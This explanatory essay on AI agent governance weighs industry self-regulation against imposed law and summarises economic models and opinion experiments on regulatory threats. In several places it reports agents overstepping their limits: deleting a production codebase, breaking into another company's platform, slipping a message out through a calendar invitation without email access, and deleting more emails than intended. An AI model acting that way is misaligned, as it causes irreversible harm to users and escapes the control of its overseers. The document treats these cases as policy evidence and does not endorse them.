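# AI agents: whether failed self-governance leads to regulation, and how imposed rules compare with industry standards

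## Self-governance, industry standards and imposed rules for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, for example to browse the web, send email, run code or make purchases. The companies that build agents govern them partly through their own rules. Commentators often warn these companies that if they govern agents badly, governments will step in and do it worse. This warning combines a prediction, that failed self-governance leads to law, with a judgement, that the law will work less well than industry standards. Either claim could be true without the other, since a failure could lead to good law, and law could be worse than industry standards even if no legislature ever passes it.

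### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

There is no single agreed definition of an agent, as Amlan Mohanty notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), but the definitions in use overlap a good deal. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, describes agents as "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems". In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. The agent changes the means as new information comes in and may bring in other AI systems, so its actions can surprise the user.

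*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless example, a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude's task was to stock the machine, set the prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The results improved a lot in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

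A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only after a person has read the answer and acted on it. That person can catch the mistake, though less reliably if, as Reed and colleagues warn, people slip into approving whatever the machine suggests. An agent's mistake can do harm without a person acting on it, and it can feed into the agent's next action. One industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the danger as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is an approximation. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, rather than the 50 percent given by multiplication. Some errors also can't be undone. Another executive told Mohanty about agents that deleted an entire production codebase.

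Agents are also harder to supervise. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, pointed out that they can work on a problem for hours or days, whereas a chatbot has a human in the loop. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Agents have already done serious things that nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform.

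### From a company's policy to a statute

Self-governance, which older literature calls self-regulation, means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, individually or through an industry body. The simplest form is one company's policy, such as a shop's promise of refunds within 30 days. The shop can drop that policy for next week's customers.

An industry standard is a written technical or management requirement that companies or a private standards body agree on. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, manufacturers agreed on the shape of the USB plug so that one firm's cable would fit another firm's device.

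Under co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules, and a public authority approves and enforces them. FINRA, for example, oversees American stockbrokers day to day. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, describes it as a privately run body endorsed by the federal securities regulator, the SEC. An imposed rule comes from a statute or a public regulator and carries legal penalties, as a speed limit does.

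AI has examples all along this range. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main cases of self-governance: the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), individual companies' "responsible scaling" policies, the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023, and voluntary use of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The last is a hybrid, because a government agency wrote the framework. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a standard for managing AI systems, ISO 42001. The European Union's AI Act is an imposed rule. According to *Beyond Training*, the voluntary cases are limited because they create "a floor that binds only the signatories". A company that stays outside can leave restraint to the others and still share the benefit of a trusted industry, which economists call free riding.

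### Kinds of rule, and a choice that is often false

Rules differ in kind as well as in who writes them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A design rule, which the paper calls "technology-based", applies to the acting stage and prescribes how to build or do something. A performance rule applies to the output stage and prescribes a result but leaves the method open. A management-based rule applies to the planning stage and requires the company to identify its hazards, write a plan to control them and check that the plan works.

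For an agent that pays a firm's bills, a design rule might require a person to approve every payment above $500. A performance rule might cap the share of wrong payments in a test. A management-based rule would require the developer to work out how payments could go wrong, decide what to do about it, and keep records.

Coglianese and Lazer's best worked example is meat safety. Federal inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a management-based rule. Each plant must assess the hazards at every stage of its process, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct and record any lapse. The department does not approve a plant's plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples, and find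 the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated meat goes out. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules can work well where companies differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring results. Both conditions seem to apply to the market for agents. The drawback is that the rules are vague, so officials and companies may disagree about what good management is.

The meat rule is both a government rule and a form of self-governance. Earlier scholars called this approach "enforced self-regulation". In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe government in this role as a "meta-regulator" that directs companies to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee them.

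A law can also make a private industry standard part of an imposed rule by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. For example, since the end of 2024 EU law has required new phones that charge by cable to have a USB-C port, and it defines the port by citing the technical standard.

The AI Act also mixes the two, setting duties in law but relying on standards and a voluntary code of practice for much of the detail. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents. If they are right, industry will be responsible for some of the Act's weakness. Legal scholars nonetheless lean towards such a mixture, according to *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025), with law setting minimum requirements and industry standards adding detailed ones.

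So directly comparing imposed rules with industry standards makes sense only where officials write detailed requirements themselves and the alternative is companies that answer to nobody outside the industry. In other cases, one has to ask who wrote the rules, who enforces them, and whether they prescribe a design, a result or a process. An industry committee can write a rigid design standard that becomes just as outdated as a statute.

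### The argument and its premises

The prediction rests on three premises:

1. Self-governance can fail in ways that the public sees.
2. Visible failure creates demand for law.
3. Legislatures act on that demand.

The comparison goes like this:

1. Officials know less about the technology than the engineers who build it.
2. Statutes change slowly, and the technology changes fast.
3. Imposed rules therefore fit worse than industry standards.

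A rule fits well if its requirements closely match the hazard and keep up with changes in the technology. Its quality is how much harm it prevents relative to the burden it imposes. A well-fitting standard that half the industry ignores may prevent less harm than a clumsy one that everybody obeys, but people who compare imposed rules with industry standards tend to judge quality by fit alone.

Companies that believe the prediction have a reason to behave well. They see a chance that a costly law will follow if they do nothing (a regulatory threat), and they can act voluntarily to make that law less likely (forestalling). Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, writes in a passage that City Journal quotes that where industries govern themselves effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". City Journal calls the political momentum for AI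 regulation "likely unstoppable" and proposes that industry design its own oversight body, to which Congress would later grant powers. On that view, voluntary action can shape the law but probably can't prevent it.

Gavoor's larger argument is in tension with the third premise. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) expects self-governance to become a primary instrument of American AI policy in the near term, because Congress is slow and factional and the Supreme Court has weakened the federal agencies. If he is right, the federal threat that is supposed to discipline companies is weak. The more immediate threat comes from the states, which he describes as producing a patchwork of AI mandates. Congress might one day preempt these mandates, and he suggests it could do so by writing a successful industry regime into law.

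The federal record in late 2026 does not yet support the prediction either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for government oversight on 12 September, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Eleven weeks later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". That is a short time for any legislature. City Journal notes that the Federal Aviation Administration was created half a century after the Wright brothers' first flight, although Congress had in fact begun to regulate aviation in 1926. A prediction with no time limit is hard to refute, and a company deciding what to spend on safety this year needs a prediction of when regulation will come.

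BBB National Programs' *Agentic AI* makes the standard case for industry codes, which is that they can adapt to new technology more quickly than statutes. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American business, so it has a stake in the answer, but it concedes that self-regulation is "not a substitute for public oversight". Gavoor is blunter about law, complaining that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". The Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* is more cautious. Since nobody yet knows how people will use agents or what the effects will be, it recommends that policymakers gather evidence, for instance through trials under a regulator's supervision, before they write prescriptive rules. This is a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that industry would write better rules in the meantime, because standards committees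 lack the same knowledge.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts two reasons for caution about regulation: regulators often lack the information they need, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily (the "Collingridge dilemma"). For these reasons, Anthropic at first backed only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. But Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like aviation's, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release. Private organisations could do the testing if government authorised and inspected them. VandeHei and Allen report that by December he was arguing that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies, which again raises the free-riding problem.

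David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law against smaller rivals. He argues that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. He too objects that the rules would fit badly, but he blames well-informed companies rather than the ignorant officials blamed in the comparison of imposed rules with industry standards.

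Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, rejects the case for self-governance outright. In IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026), she points to social media companies, which asked a decade ago to police themselves, and says that Meta concealed evidence of harm to children. She wants investigations, enforcement of existing product liability and consumer protection law, and new legislation from Congress. Her example shows that the comparison between industry standards and imposed rules rests on an unstated premise, that those who know most will use their knowledge for the public's benefit. It also somewhat weakens the prediction that failed self-governance leads to regulation, since by her account a notorious failure went on for years.

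Others take a middle position and would keep voluntary rules but back them with enforcement. In *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), the Atlantic Council argues that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

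Even the premise that engineers know more is weaker for agents than for most products. Reed and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developer who trains a model, through the firms that adapt it, to the business that uses it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. No one in the chain has all the relevant information, and a standard that developers write alone would not reflect what customers know about use.

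### What counts as failure

People use "failure of self-governance" for three situations, and the remedy differs with each.

Sometimes no standard exists. Mohanty favours voluntary commitments as the most practical way to begin with agents, but adds that without technical standards each company carries out the same promise differently and outsiders cannot verify any of it. Someone then has to write a standard, though the lack of one does not settle whether an official or an engineer should write it.

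Sometimes a standard exists and companies break it, as when a developer promises to test every model before release and then ships one untested. The standard may be excellent but lack a penalty. This kind of failure is the strongest ground for legal enforcement, including of standards that industry wrote. But breaches are easy to miss, and one that no outsider uncovers cannot create demand for law, so the prediction that failed self-governance leads to regulation depends on somebody checking whether companies comply.

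Harm sometimes occurs even when companies keep to the standard. Mohanty describes an agent without access to email that finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another agent, told to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person, deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so a law that copied those permissions word for word and fined every violation would not have stopped them. Only a better rule would have, and the comparison's premises about knowledge and speed matter most in such cases.

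## Economic models of companies facing a threat of regulation

Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled companies that restrain themselves because they fear a law. The idea was already familiar in industry. Decades ago, the technical director of America's association of home appliance makers said the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". Whether following that advice benefits a company depends on how likely the law is, how much restraint costs, and whether rivals also restrain themselves.

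### What a threat is worth to a company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies face a possible law that would cost each of them 100. If none of them acts, the probability of the law is 0.6, so each expects to lose 60. If all six each spend 30 on restraint, the probability falls to 0.1 and each expects to lose 40 (30 plus a tenth of 100), so acting together is cheaper. But if the probability was only 0.2 to begin with, each company expects to lose 20 by doing nothing, which is less than the 30 it would spend on restraint, even if restraint removed the threat entirely.

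Restraint must also be able to change the outcome. If the probability of the law were 0.9 whatever the companies did, they would waste the 30. So a stronger threat doesn't always produce more restraint. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) studied uncertainty about whether an advocacy group will get the legislature to act and about whether a bill will then pass. They found that more uncertainty of either kind can increase or reduce restraint, contrary to the common view that only a strong and credible threat works.

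So far the six companies have acted as one. Suppose instead that each decides for itself, and that each company's restraint cuts the probability of a law by one twelfth (six twelfths make up the fall from 0.6 to 0.1). A company that acts spends 30 and reduces its expected loss from a law by a twelfth of 100, or about 8, however many others have acted. If the other five have acted, the sixth expects to lose 40 if it also acts and about 18 if it doesn't. So no company acts, and each expects to lose 60 instead of the 40 it would expect to lose if all six acted. Free riding is still the better choice for each company even if the 30 counts in full towards the cost of complying with an eventual law, because a company that acts alone then expects to lose about 66, compared with 60 if no company acts.

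Restraint can survive in this example under different assumptions. One is that the probability stays at 0.6 unless all six companies act, and only then drops to 0.1. If all six are acting, a company that dropped out would raise its expected loss from 40 to 60, so none has a reason to leave. It is also stable for nobody to act, because a company acting alone would spend 30 without lowering the probability. Restraint can also survive under the original probabilities if one company has far more at stake than the rest. If the law would cost that company more than 360, lowering the probability by a twelfth through its own restraint is worth more than the 30 it spends, so it will act whatever the others do.

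Free riding can make companies want a law. If a law required all six companies to spend 30 and ended the threat of harsher rules, each would pay 30 instead of expecting to lose 60. Amodei's argument that only a legal mandate can ensure every company complies fits this pattern.

Legislators can free ride as well. *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (Saglam, 2018) extends a model by Glazer and McMillan in which any legislator can propose a bill to regulate a monopolist. The legislator who proposes the bill bears the cost of drafting and promoting it, but all legislators share the credit. The probability that at least one will propose a bill is 1 − (K/B)^(N/(N−1)), where K is the cost of a bill, B is the benefit of regulation and N is the number of legislators. If the cost is half the benefit, the probability is 75 percent with two legislators and about 50 percent with a hundred.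 The monopolist can lower the probability further by cutting its price, which reduces the benefit of regulation.

### Why the public may settle for less than a law

The best-known model of forestalling puts the public at the centre. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the threat comes from consumers who dislike pollution but find political action costly. They have to learn what a pollutant does to them, organise, and lobby against companies that are fewer and better informed. The model has three stages:

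1. Companies choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily, which may be not at all.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, they pay the cost of organising, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much more the law requires.
3. Companies produce and sell their goods, at costs that depend on the total cut.

Companies can forestall the law if two conditions hold. Consumers must do at least as well by accepting the companies' voluntary cut as by fighting for a larger one, after subtracting the cost of the fight. Companies must also earn more by making the cut than by cutting nothing and fighting the law.

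Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a voluntary cut consumers could still win a law that brought their total benefit to 10, and that winning it would cost them 4. A voluntary cut worth 6 is just enough to keep them out of politics, so the companies offer exactly 6.

How much restraint companies offer depends on what it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is very high, consumers will never fight for regulation, and companies do nothing. As the cost falls, companies have to offer more. If it falls far enough, keeping consumers from organising can become so expensive that companies give up on restraint and risk legislation instead. Maxwell and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that government money for consumer groups could leave both consumers and companies worse off by making political action too easy.

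In this model, when companies do forestall a law, both they and consumers can end up better off than if the companies had done nothing and the law had come. Companies gain because they would not have acted otherwise. A voluntary cut improves what consumers could get by fighting for a law, because the final level of control is higher and they have less to lobby for. If they still choose not to fight, they must be getting at least that much by settling. In the invented example, consumers might have won a law worth 9 at a cost of 5 if companies had done nothing, for a net gain of 4, whereas they get 6 by settling.

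The settlement in this example gives consumers less protection than the law (6 against 9), and they are better off only because they avoid the cost of a political fight. The result is therefore little evidence of whether industry writes better rules. Maxwell and colleagues assume that a given cut in pollution costs the same whether companies choose it or the law requires it. The settlement also improves only on the law that lobbying would have produced. They show that such a law requires less pollution control than would be best for society, because consumers outnumber companies and free ride more on one another's efforts, and that voluntary restraint can be even further from the best level. The result also depends on neither side's lobbying doing much to change how well the other side's lobbying works.

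Companies can still forestall a law despite free riding, but in fewer cases. If a little restraint across the industry would be enough, each company may see that the effort would fail without its own contribution, as in the version of the example where all six had to act. Because free riding makes this harder in other cases, Maxwell and colleagues argue that competition law should let companies coordinate on pollution limits. They also acknowledge the worry that companies can use voluntary schemes as an excuse. Union Carbide had reportedly cited Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

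### The test on toxic chemicals

The 1998 working-paper version includes a test using data from American states between 1987 and 1992. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent over those years, although Maxwell and colleagues describe the chemicals as unregulated at the time. If fear of regulation caused the drop, releases should have been lower where the threat was greater.

Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a stand-in, because an organised public can fight at lower cost. States averaged 2.2 members per thousand residents, ranging from 0.3 to 8.2. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they first estimated membership from factors such as education and voting, then used that estimate to explain pollution releases per dollar of goods shipped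 by the main polluting industries.

One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5 percent below the average (a coefficient of −0.018, against an average rate of 0.357). The result is barely statistically significant, with a t-statistic of 2.06. It is also modest, since one more member per thousand would increase an average state's membership by nearly half, while the release rate fell by about 9 percent of the average each year regardless of membership. States with more members also made larger cuts over the whole period.

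This pattern fits the model, but fear of a new law is only one possible cause. Education and voting could affect pollution in other ways, for instance by influencing where companies put their dirtiest plants. *Resources* (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, attributes some of the cuts in these chemicals to mandatory rules. Investors' reactions may also have contributed. When the government first published companies' toxic releases in 1989, the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, according to a study by Hamilton that Maxwell and colleagues cite. Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest falls in stock value later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

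Research on the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme offers another explanation. The programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut these same 17 chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of them fell 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of other reportable chemicals fell 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme signalled a federal threat. But *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found evidence that companies joined because they expected regulators to scrutinise them less under existing law, and that regulators did scrutinise them less. A company that joins for this reason is responding to government pressure, but it needn't believe that its restraint will stop a new statute.

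The figures were published under a disclosure law that Congress passed in 1986. In the model, such a law makes it easier for the public to find out what companies are doing, which strengthens the threat of regulation and can lead companies to voluntarily restrain themselves more. An imposed disclosure rule may therefore help self-governance work.

### When one company has to do more than another

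Maxwell and colleagues consider only cases in which every company makes the same effort. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) drops that restriction. In its model, two companies compete for an investor's money, and each decides in advance how informative its reports will be, from useless to fully revealing. A regulator can force full disclosure, but only does so if the gain to investors exceeds the cost of regulating. The companies can prevent this by disclosing enough that the remaining gain no longer exceeds that cost.

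If regulation is expensive, both companies can forestall it by disclosing a modest amount. If it is cheaper, they have to disclose more, and equal partial disclosure is no longer stable. Beyond a certain level of detail, an investor who reads a bad report puts the money elsewhere, so a company gets money only when its news is good. If both have good news, they split the money when their reports are equally informative, but a company whose report is slightly more informative gets all of it. Each therefore tries to outdo the other until both disclose everything, which leaves no regulation to forestall.

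In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, two companies facing a threat of regulation can keep disclosing different amounts. One discloses a lot and attracts investment when its news is good, while the other discloses little and attracts investment when the first company's news is bad. In risky markets, where investments fail more often than they succeed, the company that discloses little does better, so each wants the other to be the one that discloses a lot. Suijs and Wielhouwer think this may explain why some attempts at self-governance fail. For safer investments, they find that the threat of regulation can be better for investors than regulation itself, because one company discloses more than it needs to and nobody pays the cost of regulating.

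They conclude that a regulator may need only a few market leaders to participate, rather than every company. They contrast this with Dutch real estate funds, where the regulator asked for at least 75 percent participation and had no satisfactory agreement after five years.

This conclusion is hard to apply to AI agents. It holds for disclosure because one very informative report helps an investor even if the other company reveals almost nothing. But safety often depends on the least careful company. If five developers test their agents thoroughly and a sixth doesn't, the sixth company's agent can still delete a customer's files, and the public may blame the whole industry. Careful market leaders can reduce the number of such failures but may not be able to prevent a law by themselves.

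### Letting producers write the rules

The work above does not settle who should write the detailed rules once a legislature has decided to act. That question is closer to the claim that imposed rules are worse than industry standards. Grajzl and Murrell (*Allocating lawmaking powers*, 2007) compare a government that keeps the power to write detailed rules with one that gives it to a body of producers. They call the second arrangement self-regulation, but because the producers' rules have the force of law, the arrangement is closer to co-regulation than to a company's own policy.

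In Grajzl and Murrell's model, the legislature first passes an outline law. Events then change its effects in unforeseen ways. The government and producers bargain over how to amend the rules, and whoever holds the power to amend them then does so. Consumers take no part in the bargaining and influence it only through the government. Amending the rules is costly, but Grajzl and Murrell assume that it costs less when producers hold the power.

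They find that handing over the power gives higher total welfare if

σ²/(p − c)² + ¾α² − ½α > 0

Here σ² is the variance of the unpredicted change, p and c are the rules that producers and consumers would each prefer, and α is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the government gives to consumers. If the government weighs both sides equally, α is ½ and the condition becomes σ² > (p − c)²/16. Producers should then write the rules if the standard deviation of the unpredicted change is more than a quarter of the distance between p and c. If the government gives consumers more than two thirds of the weight, letting producers write the rules is always better, because their influence offsets the government's bias toward consumers.

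Rapid technological change produces large surprises, which favour rule-setting by producers, while a wide gap between what developers and the public want favours rule-setting by government. Both conditions seem to be present with AI agents, but nobody has measured either on the scale needed to apply the formula.

The result depends on producers having a cost advantage, although the size of that advantage doesn't appear in the condition. Grajzl and Murrell justify the advantage by pointing to producers' greater knowledge and less formal procedures, and they note that an equally flexible government would do as well. The model assumes that industry adapts faster, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The assumption is doubtful for AI agents, because developers often don't know how customers use their products, and a standards committee can be slow too. Grajzl and Murrell also leave out conflicts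 between the producers' body and its members. A body that can't make its members comply would achieve much less than it does in the model.

In the model, a government that favours producers may let industry write the rules when it should write them itself. One that favours consumers may make the opposite mistake, which Grajzl and Murrell expect to be more common. This gives some support to people who worry about too much government rule-making.

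### A standard that the government can't enforce

Governments also write standards that they lack the staff or skill to enforce. Volden and Wiseman (2012) model this case in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*. The government announces a high or low standard, and a company then decides whether to make a good product or a cheap one. The company faces no official penalty for ignoring the standard.

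If customers can see the quality, the company meets a high standard anyway, because customers pay more for good products that the government has endorsed. If good quality is cheap enough to produce, the company supplies it even when the official standard is low. But if customers can't see the quality, the company always makes the cheap product, because it gets the same price for either one, whatever the government has announced.

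Lawsuits and activists can change this by revealing the truth. In the version with lawsuits, a cheap product is more likely to cause a disaster, which leads to a trial that reveals the product's quality and makes the company pay. If the payment is large enough, the company makes the good product. A smaller payment is enough if the company cares more about its future profits or, where the official standard is high, if the cheap product is very likely to cause a disaster. Activists have a similar effect if they gain enough from exposing a company to make investigating worthwhile. An unenforced standard can make their job easier or harder.

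Volden and Wiseman use the model to explain why self-governance seemed to work for online privacy and failed in finance. The Federal Trade Commission favoured self-regulation of privacy in 1998 and 1999, then asked for legislation in 2000, but the Clinton administration rejected the request. In finance, regulators decided in 2001 that credit ratings from private agencies would influence how much capital banks had to hold. The agencies were under pressure to give good ratings, and banks could shop around for them. When loans began to fail a few years later, banks had too little capital to cover their losses.

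The evidence for success on privacy is that tens of millions of Americans feel comfortable shopping online. This evidence is weak by the model's own logic, since customers who can't see how a company treats their data may feel comfortable even if it treats the data badly.

Buyers of AI agents may notice that an agent has ordered the wrong goods, but they can't easily tell how well its developer tested it. Lawsuits could help, though a court first has to work out whether the developer, the firm that adapted the model or the business that used it was at fault. If courts can't do this, the threat of a penalty won't give any of them much reason to take care.

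### How AI developers differ from the companies in the models

The small number of frontier AI developers may not make self-governance easier. It should reduce free riding, because each company's behaviour matters more, but Maxwell and colleagues point out that the number of companies also affects how strict a law the public could win, and therefore how much restraint is needed. They cite Arora and Cason, who found that voluntary cuts in pollution were more likely in industries not dominated by a few large firms.

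A more doubtful assumption is that restraint is binding. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies build pollution control into their plants or commit to it in some other irreversible way. Maxwell and colleagues say restraint has no strategic effect without such a commitment. An AI developer can rewrite its safety policy next month, and a rival's new release may give it a reason to. The public then has to decide whether to trust a promise, whereas consumers in the economic model can see that pollution has already been cut. Survey experiments have tested how people respond to such promises.

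The models also assume that the hazard stays fixed while the public decides whether to push for regulation. AI agents are improving quickly, so restraint that satisfies the public this year may not satisfy it once the next generation can do more. Even companies that honor their commitments would have to keep strengthening them.

Maxwell and colleagues also assume identical companies and no new competitors, and note that, if so, no company gains by lobbying for stricter rules to raise its rivals' costs. Sacks accuses large AI developers of lobbying for that purpose. If he is right, some developers would welcome certain laws, and the threat of those laws would not discipline them. A developer that sincerely wants everyone to take care might also lobby for stricter rules, as in the example where a law binding all six companies left each of them better off, so the motive can't be inferred from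 the lobbying alone.

Finally, most of these models treat each company as making its product alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) instead models one company that develops a general-purpose AI system and another that fine-tunes it for a particular use. In this model, the first company can do only the minimum the rules require, even when that minimum is below the level of safety the two companies would have reached without rules. A weak law could therefore make AI less safe than no law, which is a reason to consider how strict a threatened law would be as well as how likely it is.

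## Experiments and polls on whether company pledges weaken the demand for law

In the economic models, companies can forestall a law only if people who see their restraint decide not to push for one. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether real people react this way. They ran experiments on ordinary voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often call for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists.

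### The experiments on environmental programmes

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports experiments on six environmental issues. Participants first stated how much they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, according to a summary of the work by Malhotra (2019). They then read about a voluntary programme and gave their view of the law again. Some programmes were demanding (containers with 70 percent recycled content) and others modest (30 percent). Either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

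Even fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict laws. The effect was strongest when every company joined, and the number of companies mattered more than how much they promised. In simulations Malhotra reports, supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 percent if all companies adopted a modest programme, and 4 percent if all adopted a demanding one. Programmes that covered only part of the industry made little difference. He concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", where greenwashing means looking greener than one is.

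These percentages describe who wins a simulated contest, so they don't mean that support for regulation fell by 50 or 60 points. When two sides are close, a small shift in opinion can change the winner. If 52 people in 100 back a law and four of them change their minds, support falls to 48 and the law loses its majority.

Experiments of this kind randomly assign each person a description to read. People who read about an industry-wide programme don't differ systematically from people who read about a partial one, so a gap between their answers is good evidence that the description caused it. Comparing one person's answers before and after reading good news is weaker evidence, because someone who answers the same question twice may guess what change the researchers expect. Neither comparison shows what a legislature would do, because respondents give up nothing by picking a number on a scale,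 many citizens outside the survey never hear about the programme, and legislators also listen to lobbyists, donors and party leaders.

### Later tests with real companies

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much smaller effects. They ran two studies with more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the US population, and used real company pledges.

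In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported a bill to put a refundable deposit on bottles, others learned that it opposed the bill, and the rest learned nothing about its position. The pledges improved participants' opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and didn't make the company's position on it more persuasive.

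Kim and colleagues' second study dealt with a group of insecticides that harm bees. They expected opinion on this subject to move easily, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest drop in support on it. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Their support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher than that of people who had not read about Walmart. When the same people answered before and after reading, support rose by about 5 points.

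Reading about Walmart seems to have affected support for regulation in two opposing ways. Participants who read about the company thought it less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought so supported regulation more. But these participants also thought the problem was already being solved, and people who thought that supported regulation less.

Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, but Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effects when a whole industry acted. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the industry-wide version of the earlier experiment. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a borderline significant result. The full sample is probably the better guide to politics, since most voters pay little attention to what companies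 promise.

The replication covered only the general public. Kim and colleagues say their results provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts win over regulators directly or lead activists to campaign against companies instead of for laws. Activists and officials may matter more than voters because they organise campaigns and draft bills. The original finding that modest programmes softened their demands still stands, but it has not had a comparable retest.

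If pledges barely move voters, neither weak nor strong pledges can do much to protect companies from public pressure. This weakens the usual warning as a reason for self-governance. A company that restrains itself to keep voters from demanding a law would be wasting its money, unless its restraint prevents accidents that would have angered them.

### The nearest evidence on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AI companies' pledges change support for AI laws. In the closest study, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people who should make the rules. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing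 and in war. Each proposal gave priority to either safety or innovation, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Respondents cared most about safety. Proposals that put it first had a 12-point advantage over those that favoured innovation, while putting government in charge added only about 3 points. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans showed no significant preference. For AI at work, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and companies.

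Each choice also reflected the other two features, so a 3-point advantage doesn't mean that almost half of people would rather have companies in charge. It does suggest that many people care more about what rules are for than about who makes them. Self-governance that visibly made AI safer might satisfy some of them, but a pledge would have to do more than improve a company's image. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and the belief that AI requires regulation, whereas people who thought AI was risky were more likely to want regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support strong rules, but this link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for how risky they thought AI was.

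It is hard to say how far the environmental experiments apply to AI, because few people can judge a promise to test an agent for dangerous behaviour, while a promise of 30 percent recycled plastic is easy to understand. If the pattern Malhotra and colleagues found held for AI, a weak accord signed by every large developer would reduce the demand for law more than a strict one signed by only half of them. If Kim and colleagues are right, neither accord would reduce it much.

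### What polls have found

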